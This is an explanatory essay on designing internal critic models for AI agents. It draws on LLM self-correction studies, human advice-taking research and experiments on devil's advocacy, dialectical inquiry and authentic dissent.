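# Designing internal critic models that AI agents do not learn to discount

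## What an internal critic is and what it means to discount one

An internal critic is a part of an AI agent that looks for faults in what the agent is about to do and states them in words. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as opening a page, running a command, and reading the result to pick the next step. Developers add a critic because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Organisations used similar procedures long before AI agents existed. In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to attack a plan, and in dialectical inquiry, people test a plan against a rival plan built on opposing assumptions. These procedures often decay into a routine in which people keep raising objections but nobody changes anything because of them. An AI agent can come to discount its critic in the same way. The design problem is to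 prevent this without producing an agent that gives in to every objection.

Suppose an agent manages a calendar, and its user asks for a meeting time that suits six people. The agent plans to book Friday at ten and send the invitations. A critic checks the plan against the calendars and flags that one of the six is on leave that day. The agent books Monday at two instead.

Working systems do much the same. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic operates in a copy of the agent's environment. Its instructions are to set aside the original task and check the work so far against the live state of the app without changing anything. It then writes a prose critique and a one-line verdict, followed by code for a better next step if the verdict is "incorrect". The agent receives all this with an instruction to run the corrected step next. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents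 against Formal Semantics* (2026) has a simpler design, in which the critic sees the history and the proposed action, writes a critique and answers APPROVE or REJECT. One of its instructions is to approve a repeated action if the earlier failure came from a syntax error that the actor has since fixed. Somebody seems to have added this rule after seeing a critic reject repaired work.

The model that does the task is the actor, and a critique is one message from the critic about one piece of the actor's work. The actor and the critic are normally language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and that answer a prompt by continuing it. One model can play both roles, because a prompt can assign a role ("You are the Critic"). *LLM-Cave* (2025), a benchmark for decision-making, uses a single model with different prompts as planner and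 critic, and still reports far fewer fatal mistakes with the critic than without it.

"Role" also has a more technical sense, the label that chat software gives each message in a prompt to show whether it came from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then presented the same claim under an outside label, as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and subject, the models named and rejected the error significantly more often under an outside label, by 23 to 93 percentage points. They often reached the right final answer either way, so the label mostly affected whether they flagged the error. This is some reason to think that using one model in two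 roles can make a practical difference.

Reinforcement learning also uses the term "critic", for something easily confused with an internal critic. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic is a value estimator that predicts, as a number, how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given situation. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a number compresses many ways of failing into one quantity and gives little guidance on how to improve. Its critic instead predicts in words what would follow from an action and explains what is wrong with it. This difference matters greatly for discounting because the actor may do nothing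 about a critique it receives as text, whereas it cannot set aside a number that the training procedure uses directly.

### Uptake, discounting and justified disregard

Uptake happens when the actor changes its work in the way the critique asks. One way to measure it is to check whether the revision answers the critique, which *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) instructs annotators to judge as a strict yes or no. But a model will often fix the fault just by trying again. In that study, the open model GPT-OSS scored 48.5% on a second attempt without the feedback and 54.7% with it. On those figures, much of what passes for uptake is the benefit of a second try, so measuring uptake without a no-feedback control overstates the critic's influence.

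Discounting means giving a critique less weight than its reliability and reasons warrant. Justified disregard means giving it little weight because it carries little information or is wrong. The two can look identical, since in both the actor receives an objection and carries on, so diagnosing discounting also requires knowing how good the critique was.

Correction is a wrong answer made right after criticism, and corruption is a right answer made wrong. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) counts the two separately, which shows how much a net change in accuracy can hide. One language model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again with another model's worked solution in view. The worked solutions were help rather than criticism, but corrections and corruptions are counted the same way. With solutions from the model Mistral, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers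 and corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and corrupted only 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. An actor that never takes up criticism has a corruption rate of zero, which is one reason ignoring a critic can look sensible.

### How much weight people give to advice

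Psychologists have a measure for the human version of this. They ask someone for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate, and ask again. Then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a respondent who dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then learns that an adviser said 1830. If the respondent settles on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, a weight of 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 36/75, or 0.48, would have given the correct date.

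Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured such weights in three studies and people's willingness to pay for advice in a fourth. People discounted advice relative to their own opinion. As Yaniv later described the results, they were sensitive to the quality of advice but discounted good and poor advice alike. Advisers' reputations formed rapidly and changed asymmetrically, in that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. If anything similar holds for an AI actor that learns from experience, a critic that raises many false alarms early could lose its credibility before it raises its first important objection.

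Later work supports the discounting more clearly than the asymmetry. In Yaniv's follow-up, 30 students answered fifteen questions about historical dates, with a bonus for accuracy. Their mean weight of advice was 0.27, but 0.44 would have served them best. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32%, 37% or 48% of the way toward the advice, depending on whether the description of the adviser suggested low, neutral or high quality. An adviser who sounded poor therefore still got two thirds of the weight of one who sounded excellent. Not everyone starts out distrustful, though. In experiments described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people were too optimistic about their advisers until the experimenters gave them accurate expectations.

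A weight of 0.27 was a mistake in the experiment, because students and advisers came from the same population and were about equally accurate. Yet Yaniv calculated that if every student had given advice 0.17 more weight, the error would have shrunk by only a further 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Considering the advice at all had already brought most of the gain. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* adds that people bring habits into the laboratory from a world where too much trust can seriously harm them, and that some discounting may be the right policy in such a world.

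The measure does not transfer neatly to agents, because there is no midpoint between deleting a file and keeping it, as there is between two dates. An actor facing a single objection usually has to either revise its plan or carry on, so the weight it gives the critic shows only over many critiques, or in how much an objection changes its confidence that the plan is sound. Judging that change too small requires knowing how large it should have been.

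### What an objection is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. Say that one plan in five is bad, and compare two critics. Critic A objects to 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. Critic B objects to 95% of bad plans and 90% of good ones. Over 100 plans, 20 of them bad, this happens:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to bad plans | 18 | 19 |
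| Objections to good plans | 8 | 72 |
| All objections | 26 | 91 |
| Chance that the plan is bad after an objection | 18/26 = 69% | 19/91 = 21% |
| Chance that the plan is bad after no objection | 2/74 = 3% | 1/9 = 11% |

An objection from A raises the probability that the plan is bad from 20% to 69%, while one from B raises it only to 21%. An actor that disregards A's objections is discounting them. Disregarding B's objections is correct because they provide almost no evidence about the plan, and training the actor to "take criticism seriously" would not improve its decisions.

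B catches more bad plans than A, 19 against 18, but its objections are much weaker evidence that a plan is bad. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between how often the critic objects to bad plans and how often it objects to good ones, which is 9 for A (90/10) and about 1.06 for B (95/90). A developer who makes a critic harsher to get agents to heed it, and so raises both rates together, pushes that ratio towards 1. In the rare cases when B does not object, the chance that the plan is bad falls from 20% to 11%.

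### Checking the reasons

A critique contains reasons as well as the yes-or-no signal considered so far, and the actor can check some of them. Suppose critic B, which has a dismal record, writes that step four of the plan opens a file that step two deleted. The actor can look at both steps, and if the file is gone by step four, the plan is bad, even though B also objects to nine in ten good plans. Trusting a critic's record and checking its reasons are separate ways to weigh a critique, and an actor can make mistakes in either. Rejecting B's objection unread is defensible if reading and checking it takes a lot of effort, but it is discounting if that takes almost none, because 19 of B's 91 objections concern bad plans.

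Some critiques are easier to check than others. The prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has the model go through a plan one action at a time, look up the conditions each action requires, verify that they hold, and write down the resulting state. A critique in that form identifies a specific step and unmet condition that the actor can look up, unlike "This plan seems risky."

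According to Yaniv, people discount advice because they have access to the reasons for their own opinion but not to the adviser's. His respondents saw only a number from a stranger, so they had no reasons to examine. The reply in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* attributes the habit instead to the danger that other people will mislead us, but it proposes a compatible remedy. Argument lets people learn from those they would not simply believe. There is evidence that the quality of reasons also matters when the adviser is a machine. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justification was bad.

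The evidence for AI actors is thinner. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used a placebo control to test very small code-writing models on 290 cases where eight earlier attempts had all failed. The models received their own failed program with either facts from running the tests or the same number of generic bullet points. The facts led to a net 15 more solved cases than the generic points, as one would expect if content matters. But the generic points did better in a small separate sample, and the models solved as many cases when they started afresh with no feedback as when they received the program and the facts, 26 each. Such small models may just be poor at using what they read, so these results are weak evidence of how a strong actor treats a good reason.

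The two routes can also interfere with each other. People who trust an adviser tend to follow the advice without examining it closely, according to *Trust is a two way street* (2025). An agent may therefore check a critic with an excellent record less and less, and so accept its occasional bad objections.

### Hard cases

Critics are wrong often enough that an actor is sometimes right to ignore them. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, five models reviewed and revised their own answers. Revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a fault that wasn't there. An actor that examined and rejected those false criticisms would have shown justified disregard, and a designer who counted each rejection as a failure to listen would have trained the actor to accept them.

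The definition depends on the word "because". Of critic A's 26 objections, 8 are mistaken. An actor that ignores every objection from A will be right in those 8 cases, and someone who saw only those cases would think it had good judgement. The other 18 cases show that it is discounting A. Correctly rejecting one objection therefore doesn't show how much weight an actor gives its critic.

Obedience for the wrong reason is harder to detect, because the agent accepts the criticism in full. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models about the latitudes of cities, then showed them advice attributed to another model of stated accuracy. The experimenters made up both the advice and its accuracy, so they could vary them freely and compare each change in confidence with what Bayes' rule prescribes. Seeing that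 an answer was their own made the models less likely to change it. They changed their first answer 13.1% of the time when it was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. They also gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. The models, which included Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, are old by now, but the results show that the same model can be both stubborn and too responsive to criticism, and that a moderate rate of accepting advice may be a combination of the two.

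An instruction can also make an actor comply without being persuaded. The models that Chen and colleagues tested adopted a wrong claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time by default, but a single instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed that resistance. The agent in *From Uncertainty to Action*, whose prompt tells it to run the corrected step, will show high uptake whether or not the critique persuades it. (Such an instruction is close to a binding verdict, which the system enforces whatever the actor thinks of it.) By the definition, this actor isn't discounting, but its compliance doesn't show that the critic works well, because it would follow a bad critique just as readily. The difference in uptake between sound and unsound critiques is more informative. An actor that accepts half of each is treating its critic as noise, even though its overall uptake of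 50% would look acceptable.

A critic's objections can also become less informative because the actor improves. Suppose only one plan in fifty is now bad, while critic A stays the same. Out of 1,000 plans, A now objects to 18 bad ones and 98 good ones, so a plan it objects to has a 16% chance of being bad, down from 69%. The actor should now give A's bare objections much less weight, even though A is no worse at telling good plans from bad.

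Reitich's accounting gives the same result for revisions. Criticism helps on balance only if the correction rate exceeds the corruption rate multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that were right beforehand. That multiplier is 3 for an actor that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. Llama's solutions led Mistral to correct 80% of its wrong answers and corrupt 5.8% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by about 50 percentage points. At the same rates, an actor that starts at 95% would lose about a point and a half. Reitich cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 had 191 of 200 school arithmetic problems right, reviewed its answers, and ended with 183. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on three benchmarks and found that always accepting the model's own revision lowered accuracy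 in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

The sensible response is to consult the critic less often, as the agent in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) does. It calls its critic only when the expected improvement outweighs the extra computation. That improvement is roughly the chance that the actor is wrong, times the chance that the critic corrects it, times the gain from the correction. The agent can't observe the chance that it is wrong, so it uses its own uncertainty as a proxy. It asks when probability is spread over many possible actions or when the top two are nearly tied. The actor also trains on its successful runs, including steps the critic suggested, and calls the critic less as it improves. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the success rate rose from 24.6% to 78.3%, with about the same token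 use as an agent with no critic.

That decline in criticism is the expected result of success, but it depends on the actor knowing when it is unsure. An actor that is confidently wrong never calls the critic, so its use of the critic would fall over time just as an improving actor's does. Telling the two apart requires counting the actor's remaining bad plans and testing how it responds when given a correct objection to one of them.

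## Experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since 1969 that tested built-in dissent on people. Most test whether people decide better when a procedure makes them argue, and the usual result is that they do. Only a few test what happens when the same people repeat the procedure several times, which is closer to the situation of an agent that receives feedback from its critic at every step.

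### Mason's rival plan and Cosier's reply

The literature starts with Mason's *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). Mason thought a good planning technique should expose the assumptions beneath a plan so managers can reconsider them, and also suggest better ones. Existing techniques often failed to do this. He borrowed his alternative from the philosopher Hegel, who held that the conflict between a thesis and its opposite produces a synthesis.

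*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes how Mason tried dialectical inquiry at a company called RMK Abrasives. Two camps of top executives held almost opposite views of how the company worked, and a deadline left no time to find out which camp was right. Mason himself presented both a plan and a counterplan, each with its assumptions. He then went through the company's operating data, such as its profit and return on investment, and showed that every figure could support either plan. Nobody was allowed to bring in new evidence during the debate. Afterwards, the executives wrote a new plan that took account of the contradictions they had seen.

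The exercise showed the executives that they disagreed about what the figures meant, rather than about the figures themselves, as they had believed. The case is decent evidence that the method brings assumptions to light. It is almost no evidence that the resulting plan was better, because Mason had no similar company that planned without a debate to compare with RMK Abrasives. The same is true of the field studies that followed, which Simko says did not try to compare dialectical inquiry with other procedures.

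Mason's colleagues later made the procedure more systematic. Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann (1979), in *Assumptional Analysis*, divided it into uncovering assumptions, analysing their effect and challenging the key ones. In a related version that Simko describes, participants also rated each assumption's importance and certainty, which helped focus the debate.

Cosier (1981), in *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning*, thought that people had accepted the case for dialectical inquiry too early. He suggested that devil's advocacy might bring the same benefit without requiring a rival plan. He and Charles Schwenk also thought a rival plan might do harm, because a planner given two contradictory plans may simply pick one and accept its assumptions. If the planner instead receives one plan and a list of its faults, he has no alternative to switch to and so may examine the data more closely.

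### One decision, taken both ways

Suppose a furniture maker's sales have fallen for three years. Half of the management team proposes cutting all prices by 10% and writes down its assumptions: buyers left because rivals are cheaper, rivals won't cut their prices in response, and extra sales will make up for the lower price.

In devil's advocacy, the other half of the team attacks this proposal. It points out that rivals matched the last price cut within a month. It also points out that the company makes a profit of 20 on a table that sells for 100, so at a price of 90 it would have to sell twice as many tables to make the same total profit. The first half returns with a smaller plan, to cut prices only on three lines that rivals don't sell. The critics attack that too, and they never have to say what they would do instead.

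In dialectical inquiry, the other half reverses the assumptions on the list. It might assume that buyers left because delivery takes nine weeks, and that they would pay the old price for a table that arrived in two. Its counterplan is to leave prices alone and spend the money on a second warehouse. The two halves then debate the same data. Suppose sales fell most among people who buy online. The price-cutters say this is because online buyers compare prices, and the others say it is because online buyers see the delivery date before they pay. Once the team notices that both explanations fit the data, it knows it has to find out whether price or delivery time drove buyers away. It might end up with a third plan that speeds up delivery of the best-selling tables and tries the lower prices in one region.

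Each procedure can miss what the other finds. The devil's advocates caught the problem with the profit margin, but they might never have mentioned delivery, because they didn't need to offer another explanation for the fall in sales. The people who wrote the counterplan found the delivery problem but might never have checked the arithmetic. And if buyers left because the designs look dated, a debate between lower prices and faster delivery could miss that too. Simko makes a more general criticism that a counterplan that has to negate the original plan can leave many other strategies unconsidered.

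### Experiments in which people read the criticism

Cosier, Schwenk and their colleagues studied the question in laboratory experiments. Their usual baseline was the "expert approach", which Schwenk (1984), in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, describes as basing strategy on staff experts' preliminary analyses and proposals. In a typical experiment, one group received an expert's plan. Another received the plan and a critique, which stood in for devil's advocacy, and a third received the plan and a counterplan, which stood in for dialectical inquiry.

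According to Simko's review, the critique usually worked best. In one experiment, 108 business undergraduates each managed a small shop that sold two products. They made eight rounds of decisions about price, product mix, advertising and promotion, and the experimenters introduced the planning advice after the second round. Students with a critique earned more than those with a counterplan or a plan alone in all three simulated markets, but they earned more than a control group with no advice in only two.

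An experiment with professional planners had a similar result. Cosier and Aplin (1980) randomly assigned 32 planners from the charity United Way of America to four conditions, and each planner wrote a report on the same case. Judges generally rated reports from the dialectical condition as inferior, and thought that those from the devil's advocate condition reflected a more appropriate degree of risk. But each condition had only about eight planners. The planners also took part by post and worked alone, so the experiment tested a method that consists of a debate without having them debate.

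In a 1982 experiment, Schwenk added a condition in which undergraduates received both a critique and a counterplan. These students and those who received only the critique did better than those who received only the counterplan. In Mason's procedure, each side attacks the other's assumptions in a debate, but the experimental version left out the debate and presented only the two plans. These experiments therefore suggest that criticism helps a solitary reader more than a second plan does. They are much weaker evidence about which procedure is better for a group that argues.

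An early result gives a reason not to judge a critic by how useful it seems. Cosier and his colleagues asked 84 MBA students to make sets of predictions and gave them advice that either conflicted or mostly agreed. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it made no significant difference to the accuracy of their predictions.

Schweiger and Finger (1984) raised a more basic objection, concluding that there were serious questions about how researchers had set up both procedures. Much of the research used multiple-cue probability learning, in which a participant repeatedly predicts one number from a few others. In one such experiment, 96 undergraduates predicted a company's price-to-earnings ratio from its liquidity, stock turnover and debt. Results with this method were inconsistent, and Schweiger and Finger's own data suggested that the order in which participants saw the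 material could affect the outcome. *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (Cosier, 1980) had also found that the order in which participants met the decision contexts was important, although the two procedures did not differ significantly overall.

This objection mainly weakens the ranking of the two procedures. If changing the order of presentation can change the results, a modest advantage for devil's advocacy in one prediction task may not generalize much beyond that task. Mitroff had a different complaint. He said that he and Mason meant dialectical inquiry as a way to discover options nobody had thought of, not to choose the best option from a fixed list, and a student who predicts a ratio has no options to discover. The objection about presentation order does less to weaken the broader claim that built-in dissent improves decisions, because the best evidence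 for that claim came later, from a different kind of experiment.

### Experiments in which groups argued

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students analyse a business case and recommend what the company should do. Each group used one of three methods: dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Roberto (2001), in *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)*, describes a classroom version of these methods. Consensus groups exchange ideas freely, look for common ground when they disagree and work out a solution that everyone can accept. In the other two methods, the group splits in half, and the halves argue as the furniture maker's managers did.

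Judges who taught and researched management then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Simko reports that both conflict procedures produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, as Mason would have expected.

In a follow-up with the same design, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) examined where the gain came from by comparing each group's work with what its members could do individually. Groups that used either conflict procedure did significantly better than their average member, and consensus groups did not. Simko adds that the conflict groups also did better than their best member. That is a demanding standard, since a group that identified its best member and copied the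 answer would only match that person.

The advantage of dialectical inquiry over devil's advocacy disappeared when the same researchers tested middle managers. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) pooled earlier studies and, according to Simko, concluded that neither method was better. Thirty years later, Fjermestad found that case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry while experiments favoured devil's advocacy, and that it mattered whether people took an active part or just received the material. I suspect the two are about equally good, and that how people use them matters more than which one they choose.

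The advantage of both procedures over consensus seems more reliable. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) cites a second meta-analysis by Schwenk, from 1990, for the claim that dialectical procedures consistently improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, say that past research shows both techniques improving on expert-based approaches. Their 1995 experiment extended the comparison to groups that communicate by computer, a setting closer to that of a critic that works in text. However, Fjermestad found too few studies of this kind to generalise.

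There are still two reasons for caution. Much of the evidence against consensus comes from Schweiger and his co-authors, who reused one design, so the studies may share its weaknesses. The experiments are also small. For example, *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the two procedures in groups whose members thought in either more or less complex ways. It used 25 groups, or about six for each combination. An experiment this small can easily miss a real difference between the procedures, so finding no difference is only weak evidence that they work equally well.

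Greitemeyer and colleagues also point out that in the usual experiment everyone receives the same information. The procedure might therefore work by making each person reconsider facts they already have, without anyone learning from anyone else. The gain would then resemble the one that language models get from a second try.

### The cost in satisfaction and acceptance

People in the 1986 consensus groups expressed more satisfaction, more desire to keep working with their group and greater acceptance of its decision than people in either kind of conflict group. Roberto explains this by distinguishing cognitive conflict, which is disagreement about ideas and tends to improve decisions, from affective conflict, which is friction between people and tends to reduce their commitment to the decision. Managers find it hard to encourage cognitive conflict without also causing affective conflict.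 Roberto recommends the conflict procedures for messy, ill-defined decisions and consensus for routine ones, where speed and commitment matter more.

Lower acceptance isn't always a bad sign. Managers who have heard the best case against a plan have good reason to be less sure of it, and may know more than those who feel certain after a pleasant meeting. But low acceptance can still be a problem, because somebody has to carry out the decision, and people who dislike a procedure can find ways to stop using it.

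Participants don't dislike conflict in every experiment. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game instead of a written case. Sixteen groups of four students played over a semester, and eight groups of four managers played in a single day. This time participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus, and Chanin and Simko report that they found the debates exhilarating. The dialectical groups also invested more in factories and in research and development, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of long-term thinking, though investing more doesn't necessarily mean investing well. With four procedures to compare, there were only two groups of managers per procedure, so the reversal gives some reason to doubt that conflict always annoys people but doesn't show much else.

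Simko's dissertation tested dialectical exchange, a way to reduce the friction. Each half of the group writes a plan and hands it to the other half, so that everyone argues for a plan they didn't write. Groups that did this performed about as well as groups that used ordinary dialectical inquiry, but perceived significantly less conflict. Both did better than consensus groups. If this result holds up, some of the friction comes from defending one's own plan, and a designer can remove that source while keeping the argument.

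### Whether repetition weakens the effect

A procedure might work at first because it is new, then stop working once people know what to expect. Two experiments are directly relevant, and neither found that the benefit faded.

In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) followed fast-advancing middle managers as they gained experience with one of the three procedures. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy again made better decisions than consensus groups. Their members reported rethinking their own assumptions and recommendations more, but again accepted the group's decision less. With experience, the managers made better decisions, re-examined their views more, reacted more favourably to the process and needed less time.

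This is the best laboratory evidence against the idea that repetition quickly turns built-in dissent into an empty routine. Managers who had started going through the motions would probably have got faster, as these did, but they would have reported less rethinking, and these managers reported more. But these were self-reports, and experience improved results under all three procedures, including consensus. Greitemeyer and colleagues read the study as showing that dialectical techniques become more effective with experience, but some or all of the improvement could have come from practice at making strategic decisions or from getting used to the task, either of which would help a group whatever procedure it used.

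The experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues separates these possibilities better, because it measured what groups said as well as what they decided. They used a task known as a hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone shares point to the wrong answer. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell and colleagues, 2013), which applies devil's advocacy to the same kind of task, describes each member as holding a unique clue that the team needs to find the best solution. In the Munich experiment, groups of three students chose among three options, and the facts about two of them looked like this:

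| | Best option | Tempting option |
|---|---|---|
| What each member saw | 3 good, 3 neutral, 3 bad | 6 good, 1 neutral, 2 bad |
| What the group knew in total | 9 good, 3 neutral, 3 bad | 6 good, 3 neutral, 6 bad |

Every member saw the same six good facts about the tempting option, but only three of the nine good facts about the best option, and each member saw a different three. A group could find the best option only by pooling what its members knew.

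Half of the 28 groups discussed the options freely. The other half used a variant of dialectical inquiry in which each member argued for one option, regardless of their own opinion. Members swapped options after three minutes and again after six, so that everyone argued for every option. They then had four minutes to talk freely and decide. Every group made four decisions in about two and a half hours, in varying order: which apartment to rent, which premises to choose for a sports shop, which manager to hire and which professor to appoint. The experimenters didn't tell the groups whether they had chosen correctly until the end. In the fourth task, the facts each member saw already pointed to the right option.

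| Task | Unshared facts mentioned: advocacy | Unshared facts mentioned: free discussion | Correct decisions: advocacy | Correct decisions: free discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 40% | 1 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 2 | 45% | 40% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 3 | 46% | 36% | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| 4 (no hidden answer) | 49% | 35% | 13 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

With practice, the advocacy groups shared more of the facts that only one member knew, while the free groups did not. Practice at the task alone can't explain this, because both kinds of group had the same amount. The researchers suggest that people find it awkward at first to argue for something they don't believe, and need a few rounds to reorganise what they know into the pros and cons of each option.

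Yet the decisions didn't improve. On the three tasks with a hidden answer, the advocacy groups were right once in 42 attempts and the free groups five times, when picking at random would have given about 14 correct answers in each condition. The difference was not significant, and the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. But the results showed no sign of a benefit that a larger experiment would have found.

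Although the groups heard the relevant facts, they chose the option most of their members had favoured beforehand in 74 of 81 cases, excluding three in which every member preferred a different option. The number of unshared facts raised in discussion did not significantly predict how good the decision was. No group found the correct answer unless at least one member had preferred it at the start.

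An earlier experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, which the 2006 paper describes, shows that this can happen without group pressure. Participants read one member's share of the facts and formed a preference, then read the record of an invented discussion that contained all the facts. Most stuck with their first choice, even when the record gave no sign of what the other members preferred. They judged facts that supported their choice to be more credible and important than facts against it. Most participants who had read nothing beforehand, and so had not formed a preference, chose correctly from the same record.

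This resembles discounting in AI agents, and Kumaran and colleagues found that language models are similarly attached to their own answers. A designer might have the critic list relevant facts and doubtful assumptions before the actor has a plan to defend. The experiment didn't test that remedy, but it is worth trying because people who started without a preference chose well.

How far the bad result generalises depends partly on how strongly people lean towards the wrong answer. In 76% of the hidden-profile cases, all three members initially favoured the tempting option. Greitemeyer and colleagues contrast this with a study by Winquist and Larson in which each member started with equally favourable information about every option. In that study, groups that discussed more unshared facts made better decisions. Dissent may tip a balanced judgement much more easily than it overturns a unanimous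 one. Dissent from people who really disagree may also work better than dissent from someone assigned to the role.

Neither study of repetition gave people much chance to learn to ignore a critic. The Munich students swapped roles every three minutes, so nobody developed a reputation for raising false alarms. They received no feedback between tasks, so they couldn't tell whether an objection had prevented a mistake or wasted their time.

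Most of the other groups in this literature had even less shared history. Simko complains that a group can exhaust a written case in a few hours and that its members know they won't have to live with the decision. A real planning team meets again and may face new problems caused by its earlier choices. Fjermestad also notes that managers with authority take part in the field studies, while the experiments leave leadership out. Chanin and Simko's student groups did stay together for a semester, but the researchers added up each group's investment decisions over the whole game, so we can't tell from their results whether the debates had more influence in the first weeks than in the last.

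## Dissent that is assigned and dissent that is held

An experimenter told most of the dissenters in these experiments which side to argue, and the people listening knew it. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies how minorities influence groups, has argued that this makes dissent much weaker. In 2001 she and her colleagues published two studies that compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who argue against the majority because they disagree with it.

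### Nemeth's two studies

People who recommend devil's advocacy hope that an assigned objection will make a group reconsider its plan, as a sincere objection can. The first study examined what people thought about after meeting each kind of dissenter. The devil's advocate seemed mainly to make them think of more support for their existing view, which psychologists call bolstering. It did less to make them explore other possibilities. Bolstering would be hard to spot in an AI actor, because the actor would answer every critique at length and end up with the same plan, better defended.

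In the first study, nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared four kinds of dissenter:

| Dissenter | Playing an assigned role? | What listeners knew of the dissenter's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic dissenter | No | It was the view they argued for |
| Devil's advocate 1 | Yes | It matched the assigned position |
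| Devil's advocate 2 | Yes | It contradicted the assigned position |
| Devil's advocate 3 | Yes | Nothing |

This time the researchers measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with. The authentic dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates.

Some of the difference could be sensible. An authentic dissenter could have kept quiet, so their objection suggests that something may be wrong. A person told to object will object to any plan, so giving little weight to the mere fact that they object is justified disregard, as it was with critic B.

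That can't be the whole explanation, because listeners knew that one of the devil's advocates agreed with the position they were arguing for. This advocate's belief was as good a sign of trouble as the authentic dissenter's, yet the advocate had less effect. Being assigned the role seems to weaken an objection even when the objector means it.

Nemeth's own account only partly fits this result. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she told Schlitz that a dissenter's power comes from believing something very different and has little to do with the information they convey. If so, the devil's advocate who held the view should have done about as well as the authentic dissenter. Her remark that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending fits better. If listeners think that a person in a role won't change position however good the reply, they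 have little reason to work out a good one.

The two studies are also limited as evidence about decisions, because they measured thoughts and solutions, and more creative solutions aren't always better. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) conclude in *Better Than Individuals?* that authentic dissent stimulates thinking even when the dissenter is wrong and the group doesn't value them. That helps a group looking for ideas, but an agent about to delete a file mostly needs to know whether the objection is right.

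### Groups whose members really disagreed

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from mainly seeking information that supported the option they already favoured. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, perhaps because groups stop looking for contrary facts once they feel sure.

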